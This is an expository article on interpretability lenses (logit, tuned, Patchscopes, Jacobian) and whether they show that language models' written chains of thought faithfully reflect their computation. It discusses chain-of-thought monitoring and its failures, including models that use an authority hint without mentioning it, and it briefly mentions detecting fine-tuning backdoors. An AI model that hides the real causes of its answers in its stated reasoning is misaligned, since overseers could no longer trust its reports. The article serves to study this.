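# Whether Projections of Hidden States Reveal Faithful Reasoning in Language Models

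## Hidden states, written reasoning and what faithfulness means

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Many current models write out working before they answer a question, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT). *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that CoT brings large gains in mathematics and symbolic logic and much smaller ones elsewhere.

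A chain of thought also looks like an account of how the model got its answer, and people use it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on the technique treat it as a way of interpreting models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends automated monitors that check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Both uses assume some relation between the text and the computation behind the answer. To examine that relation, researchers take the vectors the model computes on the way to each token, project them onto its vocabulary or down to a few dimensions, and compare the result with what the model wrote.

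### One token through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which a good model continues with "8". At each token position the transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state, or activation; the running vector at a position, as it changes from layer to layer, is the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, then

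$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \Delta_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t}),$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is whatever the layer adds. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part from a small network that works on position $t$ alone.

At the word "is", the stream starts out holding little more than the identity of that word. By the last layer, $L$, it has become a vector from which the prediction follows directly:

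$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{L,t})).$$

Here norm rescales the vector, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "8" gets the highest probability. Before the final layer, the model may have worked out "spider", an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The model itself converts only the final hidden state into token probabilities. Projection methods called lenses extend this conversion to earlier layers, and they differ in how they map an earlier layer's vector to the final layer.

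All this happens in a single pass, and the number of layers limits how many successive steps the model can carry out without writing them out. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve inherently serial problems that require more computation as the input grows.

### Written steps as working memory

Writing steps down gets around that limit. The model appends each token it picks to the sequence, and the next pass takes in the longer sequence at the bottom layer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is one run of the model and $\oplus$ means appending. A chain of thought is therefore both output and input. Korbak and colleagues point out that information in a late layer can return to an early one only through this written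 text. Attention lets later positions read hidden states at earlier positions, so unwritten computation carries over from token to token, but it never moves to a lower layer. A serial computation longer than the depth of the layer stack therefore has to pass through the text. Pan and colleagues describe attention components that read this text back, called "iteration heads", which attend to a written "Step 4" in order to produce "Step 5".

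Written reasoning can store results a model needs later without describing the computation that produced them. Levy and colleagues imagine a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time. The board would hold results the person needs later, some of which might be in a private shorthand, but would leave out the mental arithmetic behind them. Their numerical example is a program that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from those before it. The program uses the 14 to compute 42, but a reader does not learn the rule from seeing "1, 1, 2, 5, 14". The program would work just as well if it added ten to every number it wrote down and subtracted ten on reading it back, but the written numbers would then mislead anyone who took them at face value.

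These thought experiments establish what could happen. Levy and colleagues go further and state without qualification that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but scattered cases of omission can't support so general a claim. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use words with private meanings, but they expect this to be unusual in current models because pretraining on human text strongly biases them toward using language the way people do.

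*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports an extreme case of text that affects an answer while describing nothing. The researchers tested 13 models on three kinds of synthetic problem, allowed no written reasoning, and inserted a fixed meaningless sequence, such as a list of animal names, before the answer. Many models became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. In one multiplication test, the gain did not come from silent work on the question at the filler positions, because it remained when the researchers stopped those positions from attending to anything before them, including the question.

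### Faithfulness and what people confuse it with

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and most later work starts from this definition. They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

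Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They add that researchers cannot grade it against correct answers, because an explanation of a mistake can be as faithful as an explanation of a success. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies, so researchers can always find a counterexample and will learn little from it.

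Faithfulness is therefore different from correctness, and written reasoning can have either one without the other. A model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. It may also describe a textbook method when it used a different one. For example, Barez and colleagues recount how Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying digits from column to column, while an analysis of its internals found parallel pathways that included something like a lookup table.

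A text is complete to the extent that it mentions what influenced the answer. It can be accurate in everything it includes and still omit the consideration that decided the answer.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although none of the highlights would accurately explain its reasoning. For chains of thought, the relevant use is monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues say that a trace need not represent the whole process to be worth monitoring. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show that a monitor can also fail because of its own limitations. They gave a jury of three language models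 some code, another model's security analysis of it and the reference answer, and asked the jury to grade the analysis. For the main model they tested, the jury matched the human grade 42 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing "correct" would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material does not explain the jury's poor performance.

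Many researchers measure faithfulness from a model's behavior because they cannot observe its computation directly. For example, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores a chain of thought by how much it improves a second model's predictions. The second model sees the first model's answer with its chain of thought, then predicts what the first model will answer to a slightly changed question. Projections of hidden states appeal to researchers because they might reveal the computation itself.

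Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps are sound, its conclusion depends on them, and it discloses all the relevant causes. An accurate record of a bad argument is therefore unfaithful. Comparing text with hidden states cannot establish faithfulness in this sense, because it can at best show that the two match, not that the argument is good. Their completeness requirement also varies. In one place they say the text need not correspond one-to-one with the computation, and in another they ask it to put all relevant internal steps into words. Part of the dispute over faithfulness is about how complete the text must be.

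### Three questions about one hint

Suppose a model answers Saturn when asked which planet has the most known moons. Someone then asks the same question but begins with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is Jupiter." The model now writes that Jupiter is the most massive planet, that a massive planet holds on to more moons, and that the answer is Jupiter, but it doesn't mention the professor.

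We can ask whether the hint is decodable, causally used and reported. It is decodable if some readout can recover it from the hidden states while the model writes. It is causally used if changing it inside the model would change the answer in the predicted way. It is reported if the model mentions it in the text.

Suppose a lens shows "professor" among its top words halfway through the passage about mass. The hint is then decodable, but the model has just processed a sentence about a professor, and the same word might well appear in a run where the model ignored the hint and answered Saturn. To show that the model used the hint, an experimenter has to remove or replace the representation and see whether the answer reverts to Saturn. The lens reading would also look the same whether or not the model went on to credit the professor, so finding out whether the written reasoning reports the hint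 requires reading the text.

Finding "Jupiter" in the hidden states would mean even less once the model has written the word, because the readout may only reflect the model's reading of its own text. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they fed DeepSeek-14B its own earlier security analyses. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell from the hidden states whether an analysis contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. When Li and colleagues removed one probe's direction from the hidden states, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the model uses that direction, but it is not strong (p = 0.051).

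The difference between information that can be decoded from hidden states and information the model uses matters in practice. Pan and colleagues cite work on LLaMA-2 models that reliably recalled the intermediate answer in a two-step question but often failed to apply it. Baherwani and colleagues recovered correct answers from hidden states over the filler tokens, but noted that the model may not use those answers.

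Negative results also need care, because a method can miss an influence that is spread out or lies outside the places it tests. In another experiment, Li and colleagues studied hints from an authority, such as a professor. The hints clearly changed the model's answers, but all seven attempts to locate their influence at a compact site inside the model failed. A mention of the hint in the text also does not prove that the model used it, because a model can bring up the professor in a final check without having relied on the hint.

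### The dispute over where the reasoning is

Authors disagree about what to call the Jupiter passage. Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, since it hides a cause of the answer. They think this kind of unfaithfulness is inherent to transformers, which process information along many routes in parallel, while a single line of prose can follow one of them at most. The routes are also redundant, so if you delete "144 = 12 × 12" from a written derivation of √144, the model still answers 12. They conclude that a chain of thought is insufficient as an explanation unless someone verifies it by other means, but they would keep using it to communicate. They concede that much of the mechanistic evidence comes from smaller models. Redundancy also doesn't show that a written step is unfaithful, because a step the model didn't need may still accurately describe one of the routes it took.

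Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would say that omitting the professor makes the passage incomplete but does not settle whether it is unfaithful. They argue that putting a distributed computation into linear prose always loses something. In one test, they took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing a hint, kept only the cases where it didn't mention the hint, and placed that reasoning after the original question with the hint removed. In most of their settings, the reasoning alone raised the probability of the hinted answer. If the same held in the planet example, the passage about mass would make the model more likely to answer Jupiter even without the professor's hint, so the passage would influence the answer and not just justify it afterward.

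That partly answers the charge of rationalization, but it does not show that the passage is an accurate report. Text can transmit an influence without revealing it, as in the example of the whiteboard with the private shorthand, and a reader of the Jupiter passage would still not know why the model began arguing for Jupiter. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that missing hint words do not prove unfaithfulness, and they are right.

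*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) takes a third position, that researchers should by default treat the path of hidden states as the reasoning and the text as a partial interface to it. The paper compares the predictions of three hypotheses. If the written trace carries the reasoning, editing its meaning should change answers more than any other intervention does, and the model's commitment to an answer should keep pace with the text. If extra computation is what matters, any use of the same amount should help about equally, including meaningless filler. If the hidden states carry the reasoning, commitments should often form before the text states them, or without the text ever stating them, and changing the states should change the answer even where the text is partial or absent.

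Most experiments cannot separate these, Wang says, because asking for a chain of thought changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together. A decisive design needs a baseline, an edit to the text, an edit to the hidden states, a matched dummy version of each edit, and a condition that adds computation and nothing else. Wang ran comparisons on these lines with three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, pitting the best text-based, state-based and computation-based methods against each other at equal cost. The winner depended on the task:

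| Kind of task | Generated problems: winner and lead | Standard benchmark: winner and lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hidden states, 2.4 points | GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics): hidden states, 1.9 |
| Success requires a visible plan or trace | Text, 2.1 | HotpotQA (questions across documents): text, 2.3 |
| Search-heavy | Computation, 3.2 | MATH (competition mathematics): computation, 3.4 |
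| Mixed | No clear winner, 0.5 | HumanEval+ (programming): no clear winner, 0.6 |

Wang also directly compared the damage from corrupting the text with the damage from disabling the relevant hidden states. On the ordinary generated problems, corrupting the text while preserving those states gave results 5.6 points better than doing the reverse. On problems that required a visible trace, it gave results 1.4 points worse.

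The margins are small, and they partly reflect how the categories were set up. Wang assigned tasks to categories in advance and made success on HotpotQA depend on an explicit retrieval plan, so corrupting the text was bound to lower performance. The results support the view that the balance between text and hidden states varies with the task, and Wang accordingly offers the position as a default that can fail. Even if that position is right, it would not settle whether chains of thought are faithful, because a partial interface may be accurate about the part it covers. Zaman and Srivastava hold a similar view.

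Wang treats a readout as evidence only about timing unless a successful intervention supports it, and names two findings that would weaken or overturn the position. Repeated experiments with matched compute might show that targeted edits to the text change answers more than targeted edits to the hidden states, or that additional computation alone produces the gains now credited to the hidden states.

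## How hidden states are projected onto the vocabulary

To claim that a model reached its answer before writing it, or used a step it never wrote, a researcher needs to interpret the model's hidden states, which are vectors of several thousand numbers. A lens converts each vector into a ranked list of words. Different lenses can produce different lists from the same vector, so the choice of lens affects any comparison with the written reasoning. For example, one lens may show the intermediate step, "spider", while another shows the answer, "eight".

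### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using OpenAI's GPT-2. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_{\ell,t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\ell,t})).$$

Projecting an intermediate hidden state onto the vocabulary shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. This works as well as it does because layers only add to the residual stream, so late states already resemble the final one. In GPT-2, the projected predictions move fairly steadily toward the final prediction from layer to layer.

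*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the lens shows candidates such as "been", "not" and "a". The hidden step shows up only after layer 26, about three-quarters of the way through the model, when "spider" and "legs" appear. "Eight" appears at layer 29.

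*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for much of the depth of GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M, three open models released after GPT-2. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. Such a readout would agree closely with a chain of thought simply because it would be repeating the text.

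The lens also gives some tokens too much probability regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the model's average final probabilities. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match for every token. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a very small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits.

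The logit lens can give the wrong token because different layers may store the same concept in different directions. Consider a toy model without normalization, whose hidden states have two coordinates and whose unembedding has three rows, (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (−1, −1) for "the". A token's score is the dot product of its row with the state. If the state at a middle layer is (0, 2), "spider" scores 0, "eight" scores 2 and "the" scores −2, so the logit lens ranks "eight" first. If the later layers then swap the two coordinates, the final state is (2, 0) and the model outputs "spider". The middle state already represented "spider", but the logit lens ranked "eight" first because it applied the unembedding before the coordinates were swapped.

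In real models, the coordinates of the hidden state change irregularly between layers. Belrose and colleagues measured which dimensions vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and found that the pattern drifts as layers get further apart and often changes sharply at the last layer. A few dimensions with very large variance, which appear in some layers and not others, add to the differences between layers.

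### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems by training a small translator for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, which need not be zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. To find them, the researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize

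$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{lens}})\right],$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final ones. The target is the model's own output, not the correct answer, so the translator has no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't know.

The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, and is much less biased. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the lens, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately, so the lens doesn't rely only on incidental correlations.

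The tuned lens is less suited to finding hidden steps, though, because its training rewards it for predicting the output from any available clue. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic) tests it on a question with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". The lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model, while "Mars" appeared at some layers but ranked lower. A researcher could take the early "red" to mean that the model had already reached its answer, when it may mean only that the answer was predictable from what the model had computed so far.

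In the first third of the model, the trained matrix was almost the identity, and nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens's better predictions at those depths reflect which tokens are common rather than information in the particular hidden state.

### Letting the model describe its own hidden state

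A single matrix may be too simple to translate a hidden state into words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, in *Patchscopes* (2024), hand the job to a language model. They run a source prompt and copy the hidden state at one layer and position. They then run a second prompt, overwrite the state at a chosen layer and position with the copy, and let the model continue:

$$\text{explanation} = f\left(p\,[h_{\ell^*,t^*} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}]\right).$$

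Here $p$ is the second prompt, $f$ is the model that runs it, and $\ell^*$ and $t^*$ mark where the copied state goes in. One such prompt is "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which sets up a pattern of repetition. The copied state replaces the one at the question mark, and the model then tends to write a word for whatever the state represents. The logit lens is a special case in which the copy goes in at the last layer, so no later layers process it. If the copy goes in at an earlier layer, the model can write whole phrases, and researchers can choose a second prompt to elicit a particular attribute.

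Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, point out that inserting a hidden state into another prompt may put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training, so that it distorts or loses part of what the state held. For research on hidden reasoning, it can also be seriously unclear how far the first run had got. In the survey's example, a representation of "United Kingdom" is inserted into a prompt about largest cities, and the model writes "London". The first run may already have worked out "London", or the second run may have looked it up, and the output would be the same either way.

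Other researchers fine-tune a model to answer questions about hidden states, so that these inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the survey reports that such models often reconstruct the original prompt from the state and then guess at an explanation, a problem it describes as severe and prevalent. In a natural language autoencoder, one model is trained to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. These descriptions can also contain claims with no basis in the state.

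### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, replaces training with a measurement of how changes to a hidden state affect the final state. One could estimate this effect by raising one coordinate of the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount, rerunning the remaining layers, and recording how much each coordinate of the final state changes relative to that increase. Repeating this for every coordinate gives a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian $\partial h_{L,t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$. Because attention passes information forward, the change can affect the final state at position $t$ and at any later position $t'$. Automatic differentiation computes the same matrix without the repeated runs.

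Gurnee and colleagues then average over starting positions, over the positions from there onward, and over about 1,000 passages of general text, each 128 tokens long:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Each layer has one square matrix, $J_\ell$, computed once for each model. The words ranked highest for a hidden state are those that similar states make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

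In the toy model, the later layers swap the coordinates, so the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

"Spider" now scores 2, "eight" 0 and "the" −2, so the J-lens ranks "spider" first. The Gemma example from *J-Space* is similar. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and the spider concept ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens shows it. At layer 25, "legs" and "claws" move to the top.

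The Jacobian is averaged across prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a concept is with how that prompt uses it. In the question about legs, a nudge toward "spider" makes "8" more likely. In a passage about a bite, it might make "venom" more likely, and in a list of animals, "scorpion". In all these contexts, the nudge also makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point, and this shared effect remains after averaging. As a result, the readout doesn't show what the model is doing with "spider" in a particular prompt.

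The lens counts later positions because a model often computes something well before outputting it. After "the animal that spins webs", the next word is more likely to be "has" than "spider", so a lens restricted to the next token would favor "has". Counting later positions helps the lens detect concepts the model will use later. It is less clear how much these positions contribute. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites work showing that most of the measured effect comes from short distances and few positions. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that count only the current position or only later ones, and report fairly consistent results.

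Several other details of the method seem to matter little. The default version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the Anthropic paper, stops one layer before the end because the last layer sometimes adds noise. The published code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If every pair of positions counts equally, this changes the matrix only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each passage, where hidden states have unusual statistics. The J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediates even with only ten passages.

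A more fundamental approximation in the J-lens is its linear extrapolation. Derivatives describe the effects of very small changes, but the J-lens multiplies its matrix of derivatives by the whole hidden state. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the result may not resemble what they would do with that state, and only experiments can show how good the approximation is.

### Why a derivative and a regression show different words

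The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the remaining layers with a linear map, yet one can show "eight" where the other shows "spider". Adding a step to the toy model explains why. After the later layers swap the coordinates as before, they add 3 to the "eight" coordinate whenever the "spider" coordinate is above 1. This step represents the model retrieving the number of legs a spider has.

Suppose the model processes two contexts equally often, one with the hidden state (0, 0) and one with (0, 2). The final states are then (0, 0) and (2, 3). In a regression that predicts final states from hidden states, each unit of the hidden state's second coordinate is associated with 1 unit of "spider" and 1.5 units of "eight". Given (0, 2), the regression returns (2, 3) and ranks "eight" first. This prediction is correct because the model later outputs "eight", but the model had not yet computed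 that answer when the state was (0, 2).

Nudging the state (0, 2) to (0, 2.01) raises the final "spider" coordinate by 0.01. The added 3 doesn't change, because the state was already past the threshold. A small nudge to the state (0, 0) doesn't reach the threshold. The Jacobian is therefore the swap in both contexts, so the J-lens maps (0, 2) to (2, 0) and ranks "spider" first. A regression fits whatever tends to accompany a state by the end of the model, including results that later layers compute from it. A tiny nudge usually doesn't add or remove such a result, so the derivative stays closer to what the state already contains.

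The word "usually" carries some weight here. Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, says that if $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve, in many dimensions) with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $g$ is a smooth function, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope of a least-squares regression. If hidden states were Gaussian and the output depended on nothing else, the two methods would produce the same matrix. In the toy model, suppose a Gaussian distribution replaced the two contexts and a steep ramp replaced the sudden threshold. Some states would then fall on the ramp, where a small change in the state greatly changes the output for "eight", and averaging the derivative over all states would give the same result as the regression. The derivative's advantage therefore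 depends on real hidden states being non-Gaussian in a helpful way. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this connection to explain why the averaged Jacobian can approximate the best linear readout, and characterizes how non-Gaussian states and nonlinear layers make the two differ.

In practice they do seem to diverge. The tuned lens's early "red" is one piece of evidence. Another comes from the template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for words longer than one token. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for covariance. This estimates the right side of Stein's equation. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers.

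The tuned lens matches probabilities for only the next token, while the J-lens also counts later positions. Because this difference is separate from the use of a Jacobian, comparing the two lenses doesn't isolate the Jacobian's effect.

### The J-space and how much it holds

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, which give one direction in the hidden state for each token. In the original toy model they are (0, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "eight" and (−1, −1) for "the". A real model has many more tokens than dimensions, so it is generally possible to write any hidden state as a sum of J-lens vectors in countless ways, and such a sum tells a researcher nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, and no negative amounts. The J-space of a layer is the set

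$$\left\{\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0,\ |S| \le k\right\},$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, $S$ is any choice of tokens, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Any hidden state then has a J-space component, which is the nearest point in this set, and a remainder.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a vector space. With $k = 1$, the J-space of the toy model consists of three rays starting at the origin. The states (0, 2) and (2, 0) each lie on a ray, but their sum (2, 2) lies on none of them. With larger $k$ the rays become cones, and the J-space is the union of the cones for every possible choice of tokens. (Barez and colleagues' survey uses the name differently, for the range of layers in which the lens works best.)

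To estimate how many directions are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction of the state by less than random directions did. The median was around 25 vectors in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the model. With that many vectors, the J-lens explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in hidden states beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation therefore lies outside the J-space, much of it in syntax and bookkeeping. *J-Space* notes that this result does not mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information.

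The figure of 25 is also not a count of separate thoughts. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, almost the whole 80-word list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category, which the lens displays as many examples. Finding a word in the readout therefore doesn't show that the model is representing that word specifically.

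Information can also shape the output without appearing in the readout. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the top lens tokens. It did appear when the same passage followed a question about when the events took place. So a missing word is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept, particularly for things it does automatically, like keeping the tense consistent.

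In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The hidden states there may contain nothing that can be put into words, or the average derivative may be a poor approximation when so many layers remain. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They fed the model blends of two country names and measured where the hidden state fell between the states for the unblended names. In early layers, its position followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it sat close to the state for one country or the other. Something in the model changes around that depth, but the experiment doesn't rule out earlier content that the lens can't read.

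### How the lenses compare

An appendix to the Anthropic paper tests the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known single-token intermediate that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The sets cover multi-step questions, word associations, translation, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The researchers chose one position in each prompt in advance and counted an intermediate as recovered if it was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They then combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score.

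The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step questions and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets the chosen position was a period or a line break, where the next token reveals little about what the model is working on. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens directions also changed the output about twice as much as removing the directions from either of the other lenses.

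The order reverses for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens was the least accurate through most of the model, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps rather than predictions of the output. That is reasonable for finding intermediate steps, but the tuned lens is better for measuring how early the final answer becomes predictable. If the J-lens doesn't show the answer at a middle layer, that is only weak evidence that the answer isn't yet predictable there.

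How far the lenses agree on ordinary text depends on the depth:

| Depth (per cent of layers) | What the three lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0–33 | No two agree, and none gives meaningful readouts |
| About 38–58 | The J-lens begins to recover intermediates that the logit lens mostly misses |
| About 62–92 | The logit lens converges on the J-lens; the tuned lens still tends to report the eventual output |
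| Last few layers | All three show the next token |

These tests come from the inventors of the J-lens and suit its strengths, since every intermediate is a single token. Counting a success at any layer also raises the scores of all three methods. More importantly, the recovery score measures how often a lens's output includes a word that the researchers already know to look for. It does not measure how often the output includes a convincing word that played no part in the computation, which is the main concern when nobody knows the hidden steps in advance. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful and say that it captures much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers.

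### Failures common to vocabulary readouts

A lens can only fully display concepts that have their own token. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "blackmail" appears as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate entries that the reader must combine. In their tests, the J-lens's success rate fell sharply as intermediates grew longer, while the template lens's rate stayed steady. But the template lens requires a list of words in advance, and it is less reliable near the output. When the next word was on its list, the lens ranked it in the top ten only 67 per cent of the time.

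A list of words also has no grammar. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" in one readout suggest a particular line of thought, but the list doesn't show how the model connects them, or whether it does. Written reasoning consists largely of such connections, for example that one claim follows from another or that an option fails for a particular reason. A lens can show that the model had the concepts used in a written step, but not, by itself, that the model drew the inference the step describes, so the match between text and hidden states is always partial.

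The newer lenses are still biased toward certain tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model by fine-tuning. The J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which often cancelled its advantage once they combined the layers. They had more success with the J++-lens, a refinement by other researchers. It averages the Jacobian separately within eight clusters of similar hidden states, then weights the clusters so that the lens reveals known intermediate steps on a set of practice questions. Because it is fitted to reveal hidden steps, it provides less independent evidence of whether they exist, at least on questions like those used for fitting.

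The person reading the output also has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a match. The Anthropic paper reports readouts at 25 layers. For a chain of thought of 200 tokens, the top ten words at each layer and position make 50,000 entries. Someone looking for the professor in the Jupiter example from the previous section might accept "expert", "Stanford" or "authority", at any layer and anywhere in the text, and would have a good chance of finding one by accident. It is also easy to pass over the readouts that make no sense and remember the striking ones. Choosing the layers, positions and words beforehand removes much of this freedom.

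A control prompt is just as important. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about a given concept, such as citrus fruits, and checked whether the concept reached the top of the J-lens readout. It almost never did when the prompt didn't mention the concept. Mentioning it without an instruction to think about it was enough on most trials, and an explicit instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Because a hint also contains its answer, if "Jupiter" appears in the readout after the professor's suggestion, the right comparison is a prompt that mentions Jupiter without recommending it.

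## Tests in which the hidden steps are known in advance

Researchers can avoid picking out whatever fits from thousands of readouts by choosing problems whose intermediate steps they can work out beforehand. They then look for those steps and score each readout as right or wrong.

Arithmetic suits this design because the intermediate results are known in advance. Solving "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in the usual order gives 21, then 42, then 49, and neither 21 nor 42 appears in the question or the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solves it without writing out any steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tracks the three numbers with the J-lens at the last token of the prompt. None registers in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rise through the ranking together until about 71 per cent of the way through the model, where they separate. 21 reaches the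 top first, 42 follows about 8 per cent of the model's depth later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. The researchers also copied hidden states between runs and report that the depths the lens had identified were the ones that mattered to the computation.

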